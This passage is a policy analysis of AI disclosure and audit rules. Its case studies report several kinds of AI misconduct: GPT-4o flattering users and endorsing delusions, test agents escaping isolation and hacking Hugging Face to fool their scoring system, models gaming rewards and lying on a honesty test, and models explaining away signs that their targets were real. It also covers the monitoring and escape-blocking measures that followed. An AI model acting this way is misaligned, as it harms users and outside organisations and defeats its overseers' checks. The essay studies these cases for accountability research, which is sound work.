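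Much of what officials do under SB 53 is hidden as well. If a developer reports a serious incident to the Office of Emergency Services and the office ignores it, the public has no way to know, because the reports are confidential. Under the accountability argument, the office then loses nothing by ignoring the report. The anonymised annual summaries may not change this unless they also include what the office did about the reports. The regulator's openness matters for the same reason in the model where commentators watch the regulator.

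The office answers to California's governor, who could act as the concerned superior. The Attorney General is elected separately, so pressure on the Attorney General must come mostly from voters, who choose between candidates on many issues besides AI. Voters may also value the jobs and tax revenue that AI companies provide. In an exploratory analysis, Anderson and colleagues found that cities where large firms dominated the economy responded least to the published ratings.

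Most people whom a dangerous model could harm live outside California and can't vote there, but they can still complain. The Chinese volunteers didn't say who they were or where they came from, but regulators still acted on their posts, apparently because other people might be watching.

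## Have AI developers and governments acted on what was disclosed?

Direct evidence about AI companies comes from a few cases. There is only one in which researchers compared companies named in a critical report with companies the report left out, and it concerns face-analysis software from 2018. In the other cases, we know what became public and what the company did next, but we have to judge whether the company would have done the same if the information had stayed private.

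### The companies an audit named

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that classifies a face in a photograph as male or female. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs with similar numbers of lighter and darker faces. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their findings privately in December 2017, and the New York Times reported on the study in February 2018.

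*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
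| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so this isn't a true difference-in-differences, and the two companies might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. But to match even IBM's improvement, the smallest of the three, Amazon would have had to start with a gap of about 49 points and Kairos with one of about 40, both worse than any gap the first audit found. The technology was improving everywhere, but that doesn't easily explain why Amazon and Kairos were still roughly where the companies named in the first audit had been a year earlier.

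Kairos also knew about the problem, since its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. The comparison is therefore between companies that the audit named and companies that it didn't, rather than between informed and uninformed companies. If the audit led Kairos to improve too, the table understates the audit's effect.

Companies could have tuned their products to the test. The researchers made this harder by not sharing the photographs, but their published paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM made its own results look better by counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%.

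A second follow-up suggests that companies mostly fixed what outsiders had measured. For *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities. Public audits had already covered Microsoft and Amazon, but not Clarifai. On classifying gender, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. On estimating age, which the earlier audits hadn't tested, the gap was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon.

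Estimating age is harder than classifying gender, so some of that difference may be unrelated to publicity. But Clarifai's gap on age was only 11.2 points, so a large gap wasn't inevitable. The pattern resembles how manufacturers strengthened some cars only on the side that the crash test hit.

Gender Shades is good evidence that naming an AI company can make it fix a measured fault. But this was an easy case, because outsiders could run the test themselves and a fix made the product more accurate for paying customers. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon gave up more in June 2020, when each promised to stop or suspend sales of facial recognition to American police. They did so during nationwide protests about policing, more than two years after the audit, so the audit can't explain the timing.

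### When ChatGPT flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of it endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

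OpenAI had received a milder warning in private before releasing the update. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it liked it. It reversed that decision four days later.

The response of people outside the company very probably caused the reversal, since no other event that week explains it. It is less clear which response mattered, because OpenAI says it watched usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", which could cover private ratings as well as public mockery. Private ratings may even have contributed to the problem, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and OpenAI notes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.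 People who enjoyed the flattery in their own conversations could see the problem more clearly when strangers posted theirs.

Critics could also quote OpenAI's own published rules. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. We don't know whether this influenced anyone at OpenAI.

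The reversal was easy because the previous version was ready and the switch took about a day. OpenAI also promised more lasting changes, such as tests for sycophancy and a rule that bad behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. But the public learned of the fault by using the product. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, and it admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. The case therefore shows that companies respond to faults that millions of people can see, but not that they respond to test results in system cards.

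### One company's confession and another's search

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Over the next six weeks, several organisations disclosed similar failures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
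| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks, without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack but doesn't know who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three break-ins |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes what it found |
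| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its pauses and new safeguards |

Of these events, Anthropic's search is the clearest example of a disclosure that changed what another company did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's announcement prompted the search. Anthropic began two days after the announcement, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement,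 the incidents would probably have stayed unknown for longer.

Other developers learned from OpenAI's announcement that a supposedly sealed test could leak, and that this was worth checking. Nobody had accused Anthropic of anything, so embarrassment doesn't explain why it checked.

A developer that has to publish its faults may prefer not to look for them, as in the earlier example of the test that stopped being worth running. Anthropic looked for faults anyway and published what it found. OpenAI's announcement may have made publishing easier, since a failure attracts less blame when a rival has just admitted to a worse one. Anthropic's post lists several differences in its own favour, including that its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of isolation. OpenAI's announcement may also have made staying silent riskier, because reporters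 now knew to ask. Both explanations are guesses, because Anthropic hasn't discussed its motives.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Three developers had then made such disclosures in little more than a month. One disclosure may have led to the next, but only Anthropic is known to have said that another company's disclosure prompted its search.

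We can't tell whether OpenAI would have disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack. An internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it announced its role a day after confirming it. But by then Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

### Did publicity stop the training?

Both companies then gave up training time by pausing some reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI paused it on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the work had delayed its research at significant cost. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased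 models for several weeks.

The companies would probably have paused their tests even if nobody outside had found out, because the first measures came before the news. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, two days before it told the public. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, a week before its announcement.

The longer training pauses are harder to explain, because the companies decided on or continued them while journalists and politicians were watching. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to the capabilities of Astra, its next model. Those capabilities would have given it reason for caution even without the incident or any publicity.

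Developers can also pause for reasons that only they know about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two earlier examples. In February the company threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. No public scandal preceded any of this. But Anthropic had good reason to appear careful when it described these efforts, and its own account is the only evidence for them.

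OpenAI's experience in May suggests the opposite. Its staff saw agents breaking the rules, and testing continued. The company says the people who handled a security problem in early July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. So this was mostly a failure to pass on a warning, and it doesn't show that managers knowingly ignored the danger because nobody was watching.

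One company's pause may have made it easier for the other to pause. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm is more willing to stop when it can see that its rival has stopped. Nolan called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a pause, but the companies may not have begun their pauses in the order they revealed them. Neither company says that it stopped because the other did. Anthropic does say in its August post that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a verifiable way to slow down together, which suggests that it doesn't consider separate, voluntary pauses enough.

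The UK institute's report came out five days after Anthropic's own announcement, so its effect can't be separated from everything else that was happening. It might otherwise have offered a cleaner test because, like an OSHA press release, it made public what a government body had found at a named company.

Most likely, the incidents caused the pauses, and publicity made the pauses longer or more openly announced. The evidence that the incidents caused them is much better than the evidence that publicity had these effects.

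### What outside investigators added

OpenAI had promised an outside review early, in a note it added to its first announcement on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were to assess how OpenAI's models had behaved. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning.

Their 91-page report found that the agents could already produce answers to their test and attacked mainly to learn how it was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This corrected the popular explanation that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better therefore wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

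But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warning OpenAI's staff missed in May and the company's response after it discovered the attack. Only OpenAI's own report covers those. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and that its report was less technical than the one by Hugging Face, the victim.

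The outside review prompted Anthropic to extend its own search before the reviewers had published anything. While preparing records to share with METR in August, the company found a set of transcripts that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it says that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now thinks that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. This account is more believable because it is less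 flattering to Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The discovery of the fourth incident is strong evidence that outside review helps, since Anthropic has explained exactly how the discovery happened. It is weaker evidence that publicity helps, because the public would not see the transcripts or the confidential information from staff that METR was to receive. Still, Anthropic had announced in July that it was discussing a review with METR, so backing out would have been embarrassing.

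Both companies say they are now more careful. OpenAI requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI already had this kind of monitoring but hadn't applied it to the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic has built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen, and it now asks outside testers to isolate their environments and watch each run.

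There is some evidence on results from one simulation, which Anthropic based on its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic doubts how well this predicts behaviour outside a simulation. The newer models might also have behaved better anyway, because Anthropic was already changing its training before July.

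### Disputes without a referee

In three other cases, outsiders noticed that a developer seemed to have broken its own safety framework, and there was no visible consequence. The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, compiled the cases. The details below come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the group's findings.

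| Company and release | What the framework promised | What happened | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment for a model with "High" cyber capability | OpenAI rated the model "High", and its safety report conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently for long periods |
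| Google, updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | The score on a reasoning test was 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google published no new risk evaluation at launch | The existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and further tests had confirmed that the model was safe |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No release if a model lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | The model scored 71.9% | The threshold didn't apply to a coding model |

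xAI's case is the simplest, because the framework contained a number and the model missed it by a wide margin. xAI had published that version of the framework only a week earlier. An exception for coding models might be reasonable if they rarely have occasion to deceive anyone. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. The company may have trained the model until it passed, much as Los Angeles restaurants somehow reached 90 points, but one score can't show that.

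The dispute about OpenAI is about how to read a sentence. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the sentence wasn't ambiguous. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguard depends on whether a model can work independently for long periods. The company says it has no robust way to measure that, so the safeguard might never apply.

The case against Google rests partly on inference. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, customers used the new model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the previous one. But Google said it had run extra tests, and the new model card was presumably planned before anyone complained.

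Disclosure partly worked here. Critics could find the apparent breaches because the companies had published frameworks and test results, and Google and OpenAI had to explain themselves. But nobody with authority then decided whether these were breaches. Gallagher reports no withdrawal or penalty in any of the three cases, though a campaign group arguing its case may not look hard for improvements that companies didn't publicize.

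The complaint about xAI came before California's SB 53 took effect, when the company's framework was only a voluntary promise. The other two complaints came after the law took effect. California's Attorney General could have investigated them privately, but no penalty appears to have followed by December 2026. He would also have needed to know which of a company's documents the law required it to follow, which is no longer obvious.

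### Anthropic's two rulebooks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to put particular safeguards in place, or pause, if its models reached particular levels of capability. The policy was an obvious candidate for the binding framework that SB 53 requires.

Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, because it defines levels of risk but requires no safeguards at any of them. On this account, the law bound Anthropic only to vague promises, and its detailed ones stayed voluntary. Anthropic's transparency website presents the two documents as joint parts of its approach to risk.

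Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework is the closest thing to direct evidence for the earlier prediction that requiring companies to keep written promises encourages them to promise less. Its timing and purpose both fit the prediction. But Anthropic withdrew nothing when it published the framework, since its older policy remained in place, and any company's lawyers would draft a document more cautiously if the state could sue over it. SB 53 may have left Anthropic's actual safeguards unchanged while ensuring that the strictest of them couldn't be enforced.

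In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety standards, as part of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In explaining the change, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). Finding a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

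His account matches the theory about developers who prefer not to know, except that the feared consequence was a pause instead of bad publicity. The more a result would harm the company that produces it, the more tempted the company is to interpret it favorably. Removing the consequences makes it easier to report results honestly, but it also gives outsiders much less reason to care about them. An independent tester would be under less pressure, but Anthropic also had a problem that independent testing wouldn't have solved. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

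Anthropic replaced some of its promises with disclosure. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). California's law didn't require this disclosure, because it doesn't require a public report on a model before its release.

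Five or six months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. This suggests that the company would stop even without a commitment. But it chose which training to pause and for how long, and the pause lasted weeks. The old commitment mattered most if stopping would mean losing the lead to a competitor for much longer, and that case hasn't yet been tested.

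### Questions from Congress

Politicians used the summer's disclosures to ask for more information. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent Anthropic a list of questions about its incidents, and the company answered two weeks later. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient. Anthropic hadn't released the logs he wanted. It also hadn't told him how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, or whether Anthropic had reported any such event to a government.

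Casar used OpenAI's disclosures to press Anthropic harder. His first letter had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner noticed anything unusual before 23 July. He repeated the question after OpenAI admitted that its own staff had seen warning signs in May. OpenAI had also quarantined the model mainly responsible for its incident and published a full technical report, so he asked whether Anthropic would do the same. A company that discloses more can raise the standard that politicians apply to its rivals. It may also give politicians new grounds to attack the company, which gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

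He also observed that Anthropic's answer gave no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If he is right, this strengthens the case that OpenAI's disclosure brought them to light.

Anthropic later published several things Casar had asked for. It described its follow-up experiments in detail, released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. His letters may have sped this up, but Anthropic had already promised the transcript and begun talking to METR in July, before he wrote, and a single member of Congress can't force a company to answer. The exchange shows that disclosure helped a politician ask better questions, but not that those questions made anyone safer.

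Legislation is even harder to connect to the incidents. California and New York had settled their rules before July 2026, when Hugging Face was attacked. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 that month, which left little time for the attack to influence the text. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan began working on a federal bill before the attack, and it had not become law by early December.

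## Which features of a disclosure rule decide whether it works?

A legislature writing a disclosure rule for AI developers has to decide who receives the information, when developers must report, what the reports contain and who checks them. Nobody has tested different versions of such a rule on AI developers. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in India, where researchers changed how auditors were assigned and paid, and from New York City, where employers could decide whether a disclosure law covered them.

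### Who should read the report?

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report to governments, other developers and selected outside experts, but not to the general public. Only governments would learn how a developer trains its models and what it plans to train next. All three groups would get test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. A competitor would learn from an incident report how somebody misused a model, but not how the developer had built it.

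Limiting who can see reports protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details from attackers. It also gives developers a reason to take part, because only those that report would receive other developers' reports. Kolt and colleagues suggest that competitors and experts could receive some damaging reports without the developer's name, though the government would still know it. Companies should then be more willing to report, and competitors could still fix the same fault in their own models, but customers and journalists wouldn't know which developer was responsible.

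The proposal depends on government agencies that can keep secrets, understand what they read and act on it. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments would have to build much of this ability. The two kinds of information are also hard to separate, since a method of making a model safer may reveal how the developer trained it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from tests of biological risk into three tiers and includes the public as an audience.

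| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main results and limitations |
| Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers | Detailed attack scenarios, full methods and analysis, and techniques for getting more out of the model |
| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Exploitable weaknesses in a particular model, training data and private test sets |

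The tier of disclosure can change with the result of a safety test. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level, so the public could learn least about the most dangerous models.

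That makes sense for the prompts that drew out a dangerous answer. But the brief also advises against publicly identifying a model with an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. This keeps the weakness from attackers, but it also spares the developer public pressure to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be writing these reports, suggests sharing such weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set time such as 12 months. A fixed deadline gives the developer more reason to fix the weakness, because the developer can't keep it secret by leaving it in place.

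### When should a developer have to report?

Requiring disclosure when a model is released is convenient because most large developers already publish a system card then. But if the company can't release the model until the report is ready, each day spent on the report costs it revenue. Managers will press staff to finish quickly, and staff may test the model less carefully.

A report at release also comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. But an AI model can be dangerous while still inside the company. A thief could copy its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue an unintended goal and sabotage the company's research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test at OpenAI.

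METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company. It also wants them to publish their policies for deciding when to build larger models and for handling the risks of internal use. It accepts that openness can conflict with security, and doesn't ask companies to announce every capability as soon as they find it.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that rules which delay a release can widen the gap between the models a company uses and those everyone else can study. During the delay, the company could use its best model to develop the next one, while outsiders knew less about what was coming. The essay lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that might have this effect, though its author is far from confident that such policies do more harm than good.

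The concern seems weaker for a reporting duty than for a ban on release, especially if the company already writes system cards. However, SB 53 gives a company a small reason to keep a model internal, because the company never has to publish a report on a model it doesn't release.

The other possible triggers have drawbacks too. Suppose a developer starts training a model in October, finds a dangerous capability in late January, starts using the model internally in February, and releases it in May.

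| Trigger | When the public learns of the danger | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release | May, or never if the company doesn't release the model | Rushed reports that miss internal use |
| Internal use | February | Delays research and reveals unreleased products |
| End of each quarter | End of March | News can be three months old |
| Start of training | October, but only as a forecast | Reveals plans to competitors |

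A quarterly report doesn't hold up a release, so staff have less reason to rush the report. If developers make discoveries at random times, the public waits about six weeks on average to learn of them. That delay is acceptable only while models improve slowly enough for the last report to remain useful. A rule could also require companies to report on any internal model that has been much more capable than their public ones for several months, though regulators would have to define "much more capable".

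Reports before training would show whether companies keep their promises. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that a developer could say in advance who will test the model and for how many weeks. Outsiders could later check whether the testers got that time. They could also compare the planned computing power, data and training time with the capability the company expected, and ask questions if these were inconsistent.

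But competitors could learn from the planned dates when to expect a new product, and a public forecast of its capability could make a close race more dangerous. Belfield would share sensitive details only with trusted recipients such as the company's home government. Anthropic (2023) likewise proposed a confidential government registry where developers would list large training runs before starting them.

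### Results with and without safeguards

Suppose two models each give harmful help in 5% of tests. With their safeguards removed, the first would do so in 60% of tests and the second in 6%. A report that gave only the 5% figure would make the models look equally safe. But if a thief stole a model and removed its safeguards, the first would be much more dangerous than the second.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report safety test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. The result without safeguards shows roughly what could happen if someone stole the model or got around its defences. The result with safeguards shows how well those defences work in normal use. Different combinations of the two results suggest different decisions.

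| | The released model reliably refuses | The released model often helps |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe with restricted access and secure weights | Needs better safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models that are now out of date. They estimated dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models rarely refused, and also made 39 requests that were more openly dangerous. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on dangerous capability, but o1 complied with only 10% to 15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about half. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on capability and complied about as rarely as o1.

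If a score of 60% counts as too dangerous, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before release and o1 could be offered with restrictions, but if the limit is 80%, all four models were acceptable. A developer that sets its limit after seeing the results can choose whether its models pass. The experiment is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the models, since 10% to 15% of 39 requests is only about four to six answers.

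One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the model can't help make a weapon, it may not matter whether it refuses to try. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals in the current model shows whether the safeguards are ready for a more capable one. But this testing costs money, and a test version without safeguards is worth stealing. Neither capability tests nor refusal tests reveal much about a model that deceives its testers.

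Developers also need to use the same definitions. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic tested "low-refusal" models without saying how often they refused. Meta described some tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. A standard test would make comparisons easier, but developers could train their models to pass it. Regulators could require one common test and let each developer add its own tests.

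Even comparable results don't show why a company released a model. A rule requiring developers to publish their reasons would have made OpenAI explain why it overruled its expert testers when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The record of a decision would be more useful if the developer also had to write down beforehand which results would stop a release. But staff might not put their doubts in writing if they expected them to be made public, so parts of the record may have to be confidential.

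### Auditors who want to be hired again

A developer that assesses itself knows its systems well but benefits from a good result. An outside auditor may also benefit from a good result if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, many polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

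Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
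- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. The changes reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

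The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their independently measured pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread.) The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes together. One change alone might not be enough. Suppose an auditor saves 5 by making up a reading, keeps a client worth 20 by making it a favourable one, and loses 60 if caught. If repeat measurements raise the chance of getting caught from 5% to 20%, the expected loss rises from 3 to 12, which is still less than the 25 the auditor gains.

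| Who chooses the auditor? | Gain from a false report | Expected penalty without repeat measurements | Expected penalty with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 25 | 3 | 12 |
| The regulator | 5 | 3 | 12 |

The auditor has a reason to be honest only if the regulator makes the choice and somebody repeats the measurements.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, but developers will hire their own auditors, as in the old system in Gujarat. The state could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors, though it may have few qualified ones to choose from. A second evaluator could repeat a test on the same version of a model, as the engineers repeated the pollution readings. An auditor's opinion of whether managers take warnings seriously would be harder to check.

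Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution against legal limits, so an honest report showed whether a plant was breaking the law. An honest report in Illinois will show only whether a developer kept its own promises, however weak they are. For Anthropic, the result could depend on which of its two frameworks the auditor used.

The experiment is evidence for audits backed by a regulator, not for publicity. The auditors' reports went to the plants and the regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An AI audit may have less effect if the official who receives it can impose only a small fine.

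### Evaluators inside the company

Government evaluators don't depend on a developer's fees, but they need access to its models. Bowen and colleagues found that government and other outside evaluators had mostly tested models with their safeguards in place, possibly because they couldn't get versions without safeguards. The EU's AI Act gives the authorities power to evaluate models directly, including through the source code when necessary. Where access is voluntary, evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company that could deny them access later.

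In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to do so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see which tests a developer decided not to run and how it used its models before release. An evaluator might also have noticed the warnings that OpenAI's staff failed to pass on in May.

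There is no evidence yet on whether embedded evaluators make companies safer. The nearest precedents are David Rein's work at Anthropic and the company's later review with METR. Both revealed problems, but Anthropic had agreed to both.

Working closely with a company could also make evaluators less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Their own experiment suggests that better incentives can overcome at least some of this bias. Embedded evaluators would be more independent if a common fund paid them and the company couldn't dismiss them over a bad report.

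Evaluators also need a way to report serious disagreements to someone outside the company. Otherwise, the company could advertise their presence while ignoring their advice. Evaluators could report the details to a regulator and publicly say only that they had objected to a release.

### An audit law that few employers appeared to follow

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year and publish a summary. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers published only 19 audits in the first six months.

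In a more systematic study of compliance in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audits from just 18, or less than 5%. Some of the other 373 may have been exempt because they didn't use automated tools, or because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters don't rely on a tool enough for the law to apply, and it doesn't have to publish that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

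Employers with bad audit results have a good reason not to publish them. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones. If publishing a bad audit would add $50,000 to an employer's expected legal costs, the first fine would have to be 100 times larger to match that, even if the city caught every violation. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found had results better than the usual warning level for discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

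A published audit may also miss bias. When a tool scores candidates, the law requires the audit to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The audit would show no difference, but if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it overlooks differences elsewhere in the scores. They work at Holistic AI, which has a commercial interest in AI auditing.

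According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also don't settle how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. If so, two auditors could follow the rules and examine the same tool quite differently.

The state laws on frontier AI are harder to avoid because they depend mainly on computing power and revenue, which leave less room for interpretation. New York's public list of registered developers will also make a missing developer easier to notice. But developers can still interpret their own frameworks, as xAI did when it said its limit on lying didn't apply to a coding model. Lawmakers could require a company that claims an exemption to publish the claim and its reasons. Outsiders could then challenge the claim, and the company could no longer avoid the rule just by staying silent.

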